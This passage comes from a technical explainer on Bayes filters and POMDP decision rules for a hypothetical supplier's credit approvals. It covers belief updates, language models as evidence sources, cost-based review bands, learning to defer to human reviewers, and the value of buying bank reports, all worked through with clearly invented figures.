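The belief changes even when no signals arrive. With the invented figures, b rises from 3% to 10.3% after six months without signals and to 13.7% after a year, approaching 16.7%, the level at which as many customers recover each month as become distressed. A high belief falls towards the same level, so a customer at 62.7% would be at 57.2% after a month of silence, even without any good signal. This matters most for customers whose orders the supplier declines, because they stop producing invoices. The supplier should therefore check the 16.7% figure against its records. If far fewer than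 one in six silent customers turn out to be distressed, the monthly probabilities are wrong for that group, perhaps because distressed customers tend to close rather than recover.

But a missing bank statement is a signal if the supplier asked for it. Suppose 50% of distressed customers and 20% of sound ones ignore such a request (these figures are also invented). The missing statement then has a ratio of 2.5 and raises b from 4.64% to 10.8%.

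Stale signals need more care unless the estimated probabilities already account for the delay. If the system knows which month a signal describes, it can apply the correction to that month and rerun the filter from there.

Suppose a bureau alert arrives in June but describes the customer's condition in March. The alert is as informative as a late payment, the predicted belief in March was 4.64%, and no other signals have arrived since. If the system corrects the March belief, b becomes 22.6% in March and 20.7% by June. If it treats the alert as describing June, b rises to 35.7%. The alert is weaker evidence about June because the customer may have recovered since March. If payments had arrived between March and June, the system would have to run them through the filter again in date order, which is another reason to keep dated records.

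### Signals the customer controls

If some customers pay this supplier first to look financially sound, the observation model has to allow for it. Suppose distressed customers who manage their image pay on time 85% of the time instead of 40%. An on-time payment then has a ratio of 0.94 and lowers b only from 4.64% to 4.4%. A late payment also changes b much less, raising it to 6.8% instead of 22.6%.

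A signal that usually suggests a sound customer can instead suggest fraud. The invented supplier checks for fraud separately, but that check may use payment history too. A fraudster who plans to place one large order and disappear has good reason to pay for the earlier small orders on time. Sound customers are late one time in ten. If such fraudsters are never late on the small orders, twelve on-time payments multiply the odds of fraud by about 3.5.

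The supplier can estimate how often customers who later failed, or turned out to be fraudulent, had a clean ledger beforehand, and give more weight to signals that are hard to fake, such as other creditors' reports. This is better than ignoring every favourable signal that a customer can fake. That would be too harsh, because the belief for a customer who always pays on time would then drift up to 16.7%, the same as for a silent customer.

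### Language models as a source of signals

Much of what a supplier can learn about a customer comes from text, such as an email asking for more time to pay, a note in the accounts about a broken loan condition, or a contract that gives another creditor first claim on the customer's stock. Nobody can list how likely a sound customer and a distressed customer are to send every possible email, so it isn't obvious how to include this evidence in the observation model.

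Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, puts a language model's own assessment in place of the missing probabilities. The language model reads the evidence and returns q(s), a probability for each hidden state. The filter runs its prediction step as usual and then calculates

new b(s) ∝ q(s)^η × predicted b(s),

where the symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The exponent η, between 0 and 1, sets how much the language model counts. At 0 the filter ignores it, at 1 the assessment counts in full, and values in between dampen it in case the language model is overconfident. Dixon calls this "tempering", and proves that the result is the best compromise, with η as the weight, between staying close to the predicted belief and favouring the states the language model considers likely. The language model also writes a rationale, which is kept for auditors and plays no part in the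 update.

Suppose a language model reads a customer's email and returns a 60% probability of distress. With η at 1, the supplier's b rises from 4.64% to 6.8%, and with η at 0.5 it rises to 5.6%. These changes are small because the formula treats q as evidence, and with two states a q of 50% counts as no evidence.

Dixon's formula can lower b when it should raise it sharply. If only about 3% of customers are distressed, the language model's answer may already reflect that rate. An assessment of 30% is then alarming, because the email has raised the probability tenfold. But because 30% is below 50%, the formula with η at 1 lowers b to 2.0%. Dividing the language model's odds by its starting odds, which the formula doesn't do, gives the email's actual likelihood ratio of about 14 and would raise b to 40.3%. A supplier can test for the problem by giving the language model a document that says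 nothing about the customer's finances. If the answer is about 50%, the formula works as intended, but if it is about 3%, the supplier has to divide by the starting odds.

Rereading the same emails causes another form of double counting. If the language model is given the last six months of emails every month, each email affects b six times. A lower η would reduce this effect, but it would also give new emails less weight.

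Dixon tested the method on real daily share prices from 2021 to 2025 for five large American companies and a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The hidden state was the mood of the market, with four possible values from "risk-on" to "crisis". "Neutral" was the most probable state on 84% of days. In simulated trading, the belief determined how much of the fund to hold or bet against each day, and the portfolio returned 4.4% a year with a largest fall of 9.0%.

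These results are weak evidence that the update is accurate. Dixon reports no comparison with the filter alone or the language model alone, and does not give the value of η or the method's own accuracy score. The true mood of the market is also unknown, so Dixon relies on labels derived from market behaviour. The output of a language model trained on text from those years may also reflect what happened next.

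The title refers to a risk score that Dixon calculates from the belief. The score multiplies three quantities: how evenly the belief is spread over the states, 1 plus a measure of how far the belief has moved since the day before, and the average loss on the worst 5% of recent days. In the test, the score averaged 0.006 and peaked at 0.034, with its highest values between March and June 2025. Because the score includes recent losses, it can be expected to rise in a turbulent market. It is low whenever the belief strongly favors one state, even the wrong one. With two states, the first quantity is 1 at b = 50% but 0.08 at b = 1%, so the score would miss a failing customer whom the system rates as safe.

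A supplier can avoid the problem of interpreting q by using the language model only to sort documents. The model might, for example, mark each month in which a customer asked for more time to pay. The supplier then counts how often this mark appeared in the past for sound and for distressed customers. If it appeared in 4% of sound months and 20% of distressed ones (invented figures), the ratio is 5, and a new mark raises b from 4.64% to 19.6%. The model's mistakes don't distort b, because the counts already include them. The supplier has to count again when it changes the model or the instructions, and it still can't treat a request and the late payment that follows as independent signals. Customers also write many of these documents and can word them to influence a language model.

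### Keeping the filter outside the language model

Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine uses a language model at the other end of the process. In Dixon's method, the language model supplies evidence to the filter. In the Belief-State Engine, the filter supplies a belief to the language model, which chooses the action:

1. The filter receives the last action and the new signal and updates the belief with both steps, using fixed tables of probabilities.
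2. The program writes the belief as a list of states, each with its probability to four decimal places.
3. The language model receives this list and a fixed description of the task, but none of the earlier signals or actions, and names one action.
4. If the answer is unusable, the program asks once more and then falls back on a default action.

Every step starts a new conversation, so two customers with the same belief produce exactly the same prompt, even if their files differ. A language model that reads the files directly might treat the two customers differently because of the files' wording, length or order. Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that if the language model sees only the belief, its choices follow a policy in the POMDP sense. They do not claim this policy is the best one, and the proof no longer applies if anyone adds the raw history to the prompt.

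Chattopadhayay and Halder's simulated experiments support the design only on the small task with two doors, where GPT-4o, when given the exact belief, listened 1.45 times on average before opening a door. When the filter skipped the correction step, the belief stayed at 50%, and only 1 of 25 runs succeeded. The larger task, an attack on a simulated computer network, was less complete than planned because the hidden state never changed. To save money, they also ran only three of the six planned comparison methods, with 40 episodes each instead of 900.

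The separation in this design is useful to the supplier because a program can update b in a fraction of a second and record every step, and the cut-offs on b can then determine the action without a language model. Whether a language model should choose when to escalate is a separate question.

### Whether language models follow Bayes' rule

A company could skip the filter and ask a language model for an updated probability directly. Early tests gave mixed results. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested five families of language models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and found that larger and more capable models updated more consistently with Bayes' theorem. But in an example from *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a language model given new evidence failed to account for its strong initial belief and returned 0.51, while an explicit Bayesian calculation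 with the same model's estimates gave 0.74.

Other problems appeared in tests of longer or more complicated tasks. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that large language models' updates moved further from Bayes' rule as simulated games went on, which would be a concern when assessing customers with long histories. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that the models came fairly close to the correct probabilities, but their errors persisted even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule.

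Language models may also overestimate the strength of a single piece of evidence. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated psychology experiments with GPT-4o and Claude. In one, 99.0% of the likelihood ratios from GPT-4o and 95.6% of those from Claude were infinite, meaning that the model assigned the evidence zero probability under one of the two hypotheses. In another, both models combined their own estimates about as accurately as people do. In the supplier's filter, one email with an infinite ratio would raise b to 100%, and b would still be 80% after an on-time payment the next month. Dixon's program prevents exact zeros, but its minimum of one in a trillion is far too small to help. If the supplier limits the ratio of any single document to 20, one email can raise b from 4.64% to at most 49.3%.

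More recent tests show that language models can do the arithmetic well if they reason first. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave five language models an invented world with eight classes of protein, the probability of every experimental result, and up to six results. Without a reasoning mode, all five strayed far from the correct probabilities within a few experiments, and by the end they put over 30 percentage points less probability on the right answer than an exact Bayesian program did. With reasoning switched on, the three newer models came close to the exact probabilities. In a harder version that no formula can solve, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported the results of simulations it had never run, but it matched the Bayesian program when it could run Python code.

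Shao and colleagues asked language models to estimate the probabilities in their simulated cases with overlapping reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both with some reasoning, gave estimates within 0.001 of the exact answer in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. When three reports contained no more information than one, Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning switched off, weighted them as if they were 2.9 independent reports. GPT-6 Luna, also without reasoning, moved too little from its starting probability.

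A natural remedy is to tell the language model to count each source once, but the effect depends on the model. When the reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly and so discarded useful evidence, which raised their error from almost zero to 0.044. Haiku also got worse when the reports were independent, but it improved when they were duplicates. Luna mostly failed to follow the instruction, yet its answers became more accurate when the reports were independent. A company should therefore compare the model's answers with known outcomes, both with and without the instruction, rather than check whether the model obeys it.

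These tests are easier than the supplier's problem in one important way, because the prompts contained all the probabilities needed for an exact answer. When Shao and colleagues withheld some of these probabilities and described the overlap only in words, Opus was within 0.001 of the full-information answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. No method could match that answer every time without the missing figures, but a supplier reading a customer's emails doesn't have them either. The tests therefore show that current language models can run a Bayes filter, but not that they know how much more often distressed customers write a certain kind of email.

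Chattopadhayay and Halder argue that reasoning over text can't replace an explicit belief, whereas Filbry and colleagues suggest that language models that reason may no longer need strict external controls. The evidence on arithmetic now favours Filbry and colleagues, since the Belief-State Engine experiments used only GPT-4o. But they still recommend keeping an explicit belief, so that people can inspect it and it stays consistent between conversations. When they asked about related events in separate conversations, the answers contradicted each other more than half the time for almost every language model and rule they tested. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4. A supplier checks the same customer in a new conversation every month, so it should store b outside the language model and let the filter update it.

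## The beliefs at which to approve, decline or escalate

To turn b into a decision, the supplier compares the expected values of approving, declining and escalating the current order, which gives two cut-offs. The system approves if b is below the lower cut-off, declines if b is above the upper one, and escalates if b is in the range between them, called the review band.

### Deriving the review band

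Let g be the gain from approving a sound customer, l the loss from approving a distressed one and c the cost of a review. Reviewers make mistakes, so let m be the share of distressed customers they approve and f the share of sound customers they refuse. The expected values are:

- approve: g(1 − b) − lb
- decline: 0
- escalate: g(1 − f)(1 − b) − mlb − c

The supplier earns g or loses l on an escalated order only if the reviewer approves it, g if the customer is sound and l if the customer is distressed. The supplier pays c in every case.

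Compared with approving automatically, a review avoids an average loss of (1 − m)lb. In return, the supplier pays c and gives up fg(1 − b), the profit on sound orders that the reviewer refuses. Escalating is therefore better than approving when

b > (c + fg) ÷ (fg + (1 − m)l).

Compared with declining automatically, a review earns g(1 − f)(1 − b) from sound orders but loses mlb on distressed customers who get through. Escalating is better than declining when

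b < (g(1 − f) − c) ÷ (g(1 − f) + ml).

In the invented example, g is 2,000, l is 18,000 and c is 150. With a perfect reviewer, the review band runs from 0.8% to 92.5%. If reviewers approve 20% of distressed customers and refuse 10% of sound ones (also invented figures), the band narrows to between 2.4% and 30.6%. The table applies this narrower band to three beliefs from the supplier's filter.

| Latest signals | b | Approve | Decline | Escalate | Best action |
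|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One payment on time | 2.1% | 1,580 | 0 | 1,537 | Approve |
| One late payment | 22.6% | −2,520 | 0 | 430 | Escalate |
| Two late payments in a row | 62.7% | −10,540 | 0 | −1,736 | Decline |

A perfect reviewer would be worth consulting in all three cases.

### Why a fallible reviewer narrows the band

The two kinds of mistake affect opposite ends of the band.

| Reviewer | Review band |
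|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0.8% to 92.5% |
| Refuses 10% of sound customers | 1.9% to 91.7% |
| Approves 20% of distressed customers | 1.0% to 33.0% |
| Makes both kinds of mistake | 2.4% to 30.6% |

When the believed probability of distress is low, almost every customer is sound, so wrong refusals matter most. They cost about 200 per review, more than the review itself. When the probability is high, most customers are distressed. The supplier loses an average of 3,600 on each distressed customer sent to a reviewer, but nothing if it refuses that customer automatically.

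A review is worth most at b = g ÷ (g + l), or 10%, where approving and declining are both worth 0. Escalating there is worth

gl ÷ (g + l) × (1 − m − f) − c,

which is 1,800 × 0.7 − 150 = 1,110. If m and f add up to more than about 92%, this value is negative and the supplier should not escalate at any belief. That is a low bar, since a reviewer who tossed a coin would have a total of 100%. But a reviewer who only just clears it is rarely useful. With m and f both at 45%, the band runs from 9.7% to 10.3%.

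The formulas assume that m and f are the same at every belief. Reviewers may do worse on borderline cases, so the supplier should measure both rates on the kinds of orders it escalates.

### Why uncertainty alone is the wrong trigger

It seems natural to escalate whenever the system is unsure. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for two states is

−b log₂ b − (1 − b) log₂(1 − b).

Entropy is 0 bits when the system is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at b = 50%. A belief of 5% has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, but the supplier should escalate, because a review is worth 1,380 and approving is worth 1,000. A belief of 62.7% has an entropy of 0.95 bits, but the supplier should decline.

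Changing the entropy cut-off doesn't help. Beliefs of 5% and 95% have the same entropy, so a cut-off low enough to escalate at 5% also escalates at every belief from 5% to 95%. A cut-off high enough to avoid escalating at 62.7% escalates only at beliefs between 37.3% and 62.7%, where the supplier should always decline.

Choosing whichever option is more likely to be right leads to the same two mistakes. At b = 5%, approving is right 95% of the time and the reviewer only 89.5%, so this rule would skip the review, even though the review is worth its cost because it catches most of the expensive errors. At b = 62.7%, the rule would escalate because the reviewer is right 83.7% of the time and an automatic refusal only 62.7%, but the reviewer's mistakes, though rarer, cost more.

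*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, adopts a similar position, that companies should judge oversight by the advantage of intervening rather than by risk. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, adds that "high entropy is not failure and low entropy is not correctness", because a model can be confident and wrong. No cut-off on b can remove this doubt about the model.

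Sarker (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, tried to measure how much ignoring consequences increases expected harm. Two policies each automated 44.5% of 10,000 synthetic decisions, and the test was repeated 200 times. One policy used only the model's confidence. The other also used the possible impact and the quality of the sources, and its expected harm was 38.5% lower. This difference overstates the value of considering consequences, because the second policy also had information that the simulation used to generate the errors, which made it better at identifying decisions likely to be wrong.

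An entropy trigger is still defensible in a few situations. If both errors are equally bad and the reviewer is about equally good in both states, the right escalation band is symmetrical around 50%, and with two states an entropy cut-off gives such a band. An entropy trigger is also a reasonable temporary rule while nobody knows which error is worse. It can also help collect training examples, because uncertain cases are often the most useful to label.

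Entropy can also be one of several triggers, as in the gate from *The Stochastic Gap*. The gate's conditions include the entropy of the next step and the money at stake, so it can escalate a large order that an entropy trigger alone would miss. But no condition compares escalating with approving or declining, so the gate can still escalate cases that a company should decline.

### From Chow's reject option to learning to defer

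The review band goes back to early work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for rejecting a case and relates the share of rejected cases to the share of errors. For two classes, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes Chow's rule as a band: reject when the probability of one class is between c and 1 − c, where c is the cost of a rejection as a fraction of the cost of an error. If rejecting costs 5% as much as an error, the band runs from 5% to 95%.

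The same paper points out that the rule requires knowing only which side of each cut-off a probability is on, not its exact value. For the supplier, the decision is to decline whether b is 40% or 90%. But an error of one percentage point near 2.4% can change the decision.

Chow's rule treats both errors as equally costly. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) gives the version for unequal costs. Its example system predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. Missing a warm day costs 100 times as much as a review, and a false alarm costs three times as much as a review. If the reviewer is always right, the system should escalate a day it considers safe when the risk of error is above 1%, and a day it considers dangerous when that risk is above 33.3%. The same calculation gives the supplier's first band, which runs from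 150 ÷ 18,000 to 1 − 150 ÷ 2,000.

Chow's rule assigns every rejection the same fixed cost, whatever happens to the case afterwards. Learning to defer instead models the person who receives the case. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces this approach to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) give a general formula that allows any cost for an error by the system or the expert, and show that Chow's fixed cost is a special case. In the simplest version, all errors cost the same and asking the expert is free, so the system defers when the expert is at least as likely as the system to be right. That version would mishandle the supplier's orders at 5% and 62.7%, as shown above, so the supplier needs the general formula.

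Mozannar and Sontag also explain why training the predictor and the deferral rule together can work better. In their example, an expert classifies one group of cases perfectly, so a simple predictor does best if it specialises in the other group. A predictor trained on its own is fitted to both groups and may fit neither. The supplier's filter can't specialise, because it has to keep a belief for every customer, but the supplier can use different bands for different groups. Suppose the supplier's reviewer knows the building trade well and approves only 5% of distressed builders but 40% of distressed retailers, while still refusing 10% of sound customers in each group. The band then runs from 2.0% to 61.1% for builders and from 3.2% to 18.3% for retailers. At b = 40%, the supplier should escalate a builder's order and decline a retailer's.

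Shaikh applies the idea to a small language model that can hand a task to a larger one partway through. At the end of the task, the small model should hand over if its probability of success is below q − γ ÷ L, where q is the larger model's success rate, γ is the cost of the handover and L is the cost of a wrong answer. Earlier on, it may be better to continue for another step, because that provides more evidence. Shaikh proves that, under simplifying assumptions, the best policy is still to hand over when the believed probability of success falls below a cut-off, but the cut-off can change over time. The supplier's one-step rule also ignores the value of future information, such as the payment record the supplier gains by approving an order.

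### What happened in tests

The river study by Yu and colleagues shows why probabilities near the lower cut-off need to be accurate. They compared Chow's rule, using the predictor's own confidence, with a separate model trained to predict the predictor's errors. The separate model was slightly better at ranking days by risk of error. But with a perfect simulated reviewer, it cost 0.567 review fees a day, against 0.416 for Chow's rule, and escalated 44.0% of days instead of 31.0%. It had only 1,195 training examples for estimating risks close to 1%. The same difficulty would arise in estimating a risk around 2.4% for a supplier with few failures on record.

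The study also tested a simulated reviewer who was right only 70% of the time. When the rule allowed for the reviewer's mistakes, the share of days escalated fell from 44.0% to 36.8%, as expected with the narrower band, and the cost fell from 1.994 to 1.563. But the cost was lower still, at 0.596, under an automatic rule with a cost-based cut-off and no reviewer.

The likely reason is that the escalation rule compared review only with the most probable answer, so it could not automatically choose a less probable but more cautious one. The supplier would make the same mistake if it compared escalating only with approving whenever b was below 50%. At b = 40%, it would escalate, because escalating loses 510 on average and approving loses 6,000, even though declining loses nothing. Where the law permits automatic refusals, the system should always compare all three actions.

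A company could instead let a language model decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight language models on tasks that included loan approval. They told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be and found its threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. The threshold was about 54% for GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, and about 91% or higher for four other models. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

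The right threshold depends on costs, and is 75% if a wrong action costs four times as much as an escalation. Measured against this threshold, GPT-5-mini made the right choice in 64.7% of cases by default, and in 87.1% when the prompt stated the costs and the model could reason for longer. Qwen3.5-9B made almost no mistakes after training on worked examples, as long as the prompt gave the accuracy of the prediction. Newer models may do better without such training. But once the supplier has b and the costs, an ordinary program can apply the cut-offs without error, so this step doesn't need a language model.

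### Larger orders

A larger order costs roughly the same to review as a smaller one, but its possible gain and loss are greater. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejection can vary from case to case. The supplier can do the same by using each order's own g and l in its formulas. The table uses the same proportions and the same fallible reviewer as the invented example.

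| Gain if sound | Loss if distressed | Review band |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,800 | None: approve below 10%, decline above |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 3.4% to 27.8% |
| 2,000 | 18,000 | 2.4% to 30.6% |
| 20,000 | 180,000 | 1.5% to 33.1% |

If the gain is below about 240, a review costs more than it can save at any belief. This justifies a minimum order size for reviews, but not the common rule of escalating every order above a set amount. Even for very large orders, the band of beliefs that justify escalation stays between 1.4% and 33.3%, because the cost of the reviewer's mistakes grows with the order.

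The table also assumes that the size of the order doesn't affect b. If distressed customers are more likely to place unusually large orders, the supplier should update b based on the order's size before using the table.

### More than two hidden states

With two states, the cut-offs are two points on a line. If the supplier could also be fraudulent, a belief consists of three probabilities and is a point in a triangle. The value of each action is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so straight lines separate the regions where each action is best. The total risk alone is no longer enough to choose the action.

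A third state also requires a choice between reviewers. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) suggests pricing each expert as a fee plus a penalty for errors. In an invented example, a credit analyst costs 150 and approves 20% of distressed customers and 80% of fraudulent ones. A fraud investigator costs 400 and approves 80% of distressed customers, because their identities are genuine, but only 10% of fraudulent ones. Both refuse 10% of sound customers. Fraud also loses 18,000.

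| Belief | Approve | Credit analyst | Fraud investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sound, 9% distressed, 1% fraudulent | 0 | 1,002 | −94 |
| 90% sound, 1% distressed, 9% fraudulent | 0 | 138 | 914 |

Both customers have a 10% chance of not paying, so a single risk score would treat them alike. They should go to different reviewers.

Entropy becomes even less useful with more than two states. If a customer is 1% likely to be sound, 50% likely to be distressed and 49% likely to be fraudulent, the entropy is 1.07 bits, above the two-state maximum of 1 bit. But the supplier should decline the order whether the customer is distressed or fraudulent.

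### Costs that are hard to price

The review fee and the value of the goods are easy to find. Other costs, such as delay and lost customers, don't appear on any invoice, but the supplier can often include them by adjusting one of the five quantities in the formulas.

Delay can be treated as an increase in f. Suppose 5% of the sound customers whom the reviewer would approve cancel because the review takes too long. Escalation then loses 14.5% of sound orders instead of 10%, and the escalation band narrows from 2.4%–30.6% to 3.0%–29.4%. Delay depends on how busy the reviewers are. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) notes that when expert capacity is limited, the cost of deferring a case changes with the state of the system. The cut-off between approving and escalating, if calculated for a quiet week, may therefore be too low in a busy one.

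A wrongly refused customer may take future orders elsewhere. If one in ten does, and each would have brought in another 10,000 of profit, a wrong refusal costs an extra 1,000 on average. The supplier can add this amount to g, since only the differences between the actions matter. The band then runs from 3.1% to 40.5%. Both ends rise because refusing a sound customer now costs more, whether the system or the reviewer does it.

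Damage to reputation is harder to express as an amount, but the supplier can calculate how large it would have to be to change a decision. At b = 2.1%, approving is better than escalating by only 43. The order should go to a reviewer if approving a distressed customer does more than about 2,600 of damage beyond the 18,000. A manager who can't put a figure on the damage to reputation may still be able to say whether it is more than 2,600.

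Another approach is to try a wide range of costs and see how much the cut-offs change. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) did this for robots that can defer when uncertain. When an error cost half as much as a deferral, the best rule was to act every time, but when it cost 20 times as much, the best rule was to defer whenever the robot's uncertainty score exceeded 0.236. Yu and colleagues varied the cost of missing a warm day from 1 to 500 times the review fee. The share of days escalated rose from 1.7% but levelled off at 44.0%, so beyond some point the exact cost hardly affected the workload.

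If the costs remain unknown, a company can set limits on workload or performance instead. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes a method based on two limits on rejection rates. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) studies how performance targets affect the best pair of cut-offs. These methods still involve a judgement about cost, because a company that limits reviews to 5% of orders is implicitly deciding that one more review isn't worth the money. Sarker argues that such weights are "governance decisions, not hidden model parameters" and that accountable people should approve and document them. For the supplier, this means that the finance director, not the programmer, should approve the 18,000.

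### Avoiding rare large losses

In an expected value, one loss of 180,000 counts the same as ten losses of 18,000. In *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021), Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues argue that this is reasonable only if what matters is the result over many runs. They design POMDP policies that use other measures of risk, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result in the worst fraction ε of cases. When ε is 100%, CVaR equals the expected value, and as ε approaches 0, it approaches the worst case.

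The supplier could choose the action with the best CVaR for each order. If ε is 50%, for example, only the worse half of the possible outcomes counts. With the same fallible reviewer, the cut-offs would be:

| Share of worst outcomes counted (ε) | Review band |
|---|---|
| 100% (expected value) | 2.4% to 30.6% |
| 50% | 1.9% to 13.4% |
| 25% | 1.6% to 4.9% |
| 5% | None: approve below 0.5%, decline above |

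As the supplier becomes more cautious, the escalation band shrinks and then disappears, because declining has no risk in this example, whereas escalating always costs 150 and sometimes ends in a wrong approval. At ε = 5%, the worst outcomes of a review always include paying the fee and earning nothing, so the supplier would rather decline. It would refuse a customer with a 1% chance of distress, even though approving the order would earn 1,800 on average.

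For a supplier with many small orders, measuring the tail risk of all orders together makes more sense. If 1,000 customers each have an independent 1% chance of distress, approving all the orders earns 1.8 million on average. Even the worst 5% of outcomes average about 1.7 million, so the supplier has little reason to decide by anything other than expected value.

Tail risk matters more when one order is large enough to threaten the supplier's survival, or when many customers could fail in the same recession. Ahmadi and colleagues' method can also use a risk measure as a constraint, so the supplier could keep the expected-value cut-offs for ordinary orders and limit its losses in the worst 5% of outcomes across all its customers. It would then have to reduce or refuse any new order that would exceed that limit, even if b was well below 2.4%.

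## Gathering more evidence before escalating

A company that is unsure about an order can gather more evidence before escalating it to a reviewer. The hypothetical supplier can buy a report from the customer's bank for 40. The report is adverse with probability 0.80 if the customer is distressed and 0.15 if the customer is sound. Buying the report is a fourth action, alongside approving, declining and escalating. It leaves the order undecided, so its value depends on what the supplier does after reading the report.

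### What the bank report is worth

After one late payment, b is 22.6%, and escalating at once is worth about 430. To find the value of buying the report first, the supplier works through four steps:

1. It calculates how likely each result is. The chance of an adverse report is 0.80 × 22.6% + 0.15 × 77.4% = 29.7%, which leaves 70.3% for a clean one.
2. It updates the belief for each result. An adverse report raises b to 60.9%, and a clean one lowers it to 6.4%.
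3. It finds the best action at each new belief. At 60.9%, escalating loses 1,638 on average and approving loses far more, so the supplier declines and earns 0. At 6.4%, escalating is worth 1,303 and approving 714, so it escalates.
4. It averages the two results and subtracts the price: 70.3% × 1,303 + 29.7% × 0 − 40 = 876.

Buying the report first is therefore worth 446 more than escalating at once. All of this gain comes from adverse reports, since after a clean report the supplier escalates as it would have done anyway. An adverse report, which occurs 29.7% of the time, leads the supplier to decline and avoid an average loss of 1,638. This saves about 486 on average, before subtracting the price of the report.

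Information has value only when it can change the action. If b is 0.3%, an adverse report raises it about fivefold to 1.6%, which is still low enough for the supplier to approve. If b is 70%, a clean report halves it to 35%, but the supplier still declines. In both cases the report changes the supplier's estimate of the risk but not its decision, so it has no value even if the bank provides it for free.

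The same reasoning limits the value of any evidence. If the supplier could learn the customer's true condition, it would earn 2,000 from the 77.4% of such customers who are sound and lose nothing on the rest, an average of 1,548. It should therefore never pay more than 1,118 for any evidence at b = 22.6%.

### When to buy it

The supplier can compare plans that specify what to do after each result. The table lists the plans that matter, with all fees deducted.

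| Plan | Value if sound | Value if distressed | Best when b is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 2,000 | −18,000 | below 0.8% |
| Buy; approve if clean, escalate if adverse | 1,907.5 | −6,640 | 0.8% to 7.6% |
| Buy; approve if clean, decline if adverse | 1,660 | −3,640 | 7.6% to 9.5% |
| Buy; escalate if clean, decline if adverse | 1,362.5 | −790 | 9.5% to 63.3% |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | above 63.3% |
| Escalate at once | 1,650 | −3,750 | never |

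Escalating at once is never the best choice, because the plan that uses only the report does better whether the customer is sound or distressed. The report catches as many distressed customers as the reviewer and costs 110 less, though it wrongly flags 15% of sound customers instead of 10%. This result depends on the invented prices. If the report cost 60, escalating at once would be best when the probability of distress is between about 7.5% and 9.5%.

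The review band from the previous section, 2.4% to 30.6%, now applies to the belief after the report. For customers who start at 4.64%, getting the report first reduces the share sent to a reviewer from 100% to 18% and raises the average value of the order from 1,399 to 1,511.

These figures assume that the reviewer makes the same share of mistakes whatever the report shows. If the reviewer already reads the same bank report, the supplier counts the same evidence twice, and a review after a clean report adds less than calculated. Even then, buying the report at b = 22.6% is worth at least 462, because the supplier can skip the reviewer and approve after a clean result.

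### Working backwards from the last decision

Suppose the customer also has an account at another bank, which sells an equally accurate report for 40, and that the two reports are independent once the customer's condition is known. The supplier first works out what it would do after the first report. At 6.4%, buying the second report is worth 1,358, compared with 1,303 for escalating. At 60.9%, it is worth 52, compared with 0 for declining. Buying the first report with the option of a second is then worth

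70.3% × 1,358 + 29.7% × 52 − 40 = 930.

The option of a second report adds 54 to the 876. With that option, the supplier no longer declines immediately after an adverse first report.

This way of calculating from the last decision to the first is called dynamic programming. For a POMDP, the calculation runs over beliefs. Let Vₙ(b) be the highest expected value the supplier can achieve when it holds belief b and has n decisions left. Then

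Vₙ(b) = max over a of [R(b, a) + β × Σ P(o | b, a) × Vₙ₋₁(b′)].

R(b, a) is the expected immediate payoff of action a, β is the discount factor, and the sum covers every signal o that could follow. The new belief b′ comes from the Bayes filter. For the bank report, R is −40, and β is 1 because the result arrives before the next order.

The formula also includes the value of future information, which the one-step cut-offs leave out. A report bought today still informs next month's belief, so it is worth more for customers who return often.

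### Why the value function is made of straight lines

Each plan in the table has one value if the customer is sound and another if it is distressed. Its expected value is the average of the two, weighted by b, so each plan is a straight line when plotted against b. The value function is the height of the highest line at each belief. If the number of decisions, actions and signals is limited, there are finitely many plans, so the value function has finitely many straight pieces. It is convex, meaning its slope never decreases from left to right, because one line can overtake another only if its slope is higher. The supplier's value function falls steeply at low beliefs, then less steeply, and is flat where declining is best.

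Information can help even though it doesn't change the belief on average, because the value curve is convex. The two possible beliefs after the bank report, 6.4% and 60.9%, average 22.6% when weighted by their probabilities. Shaikh compares this to an option on a share, which is valuable even when nobody expects the share price to rise or fall. On a convex curve, the average of the values at two points is at least as high as the value at their average. Free evidence therefore never lowers a supplier's expected value if the supplier uses it optimally. If both possible beliefs lie on the same straight piece of the curve, the average of the values equals the value at the average, and the evidence has no value.

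Better signals may reduce the value of a supplier's policy if that policy isn't optimal. Monahan mentions research into the conditions under which they don't.

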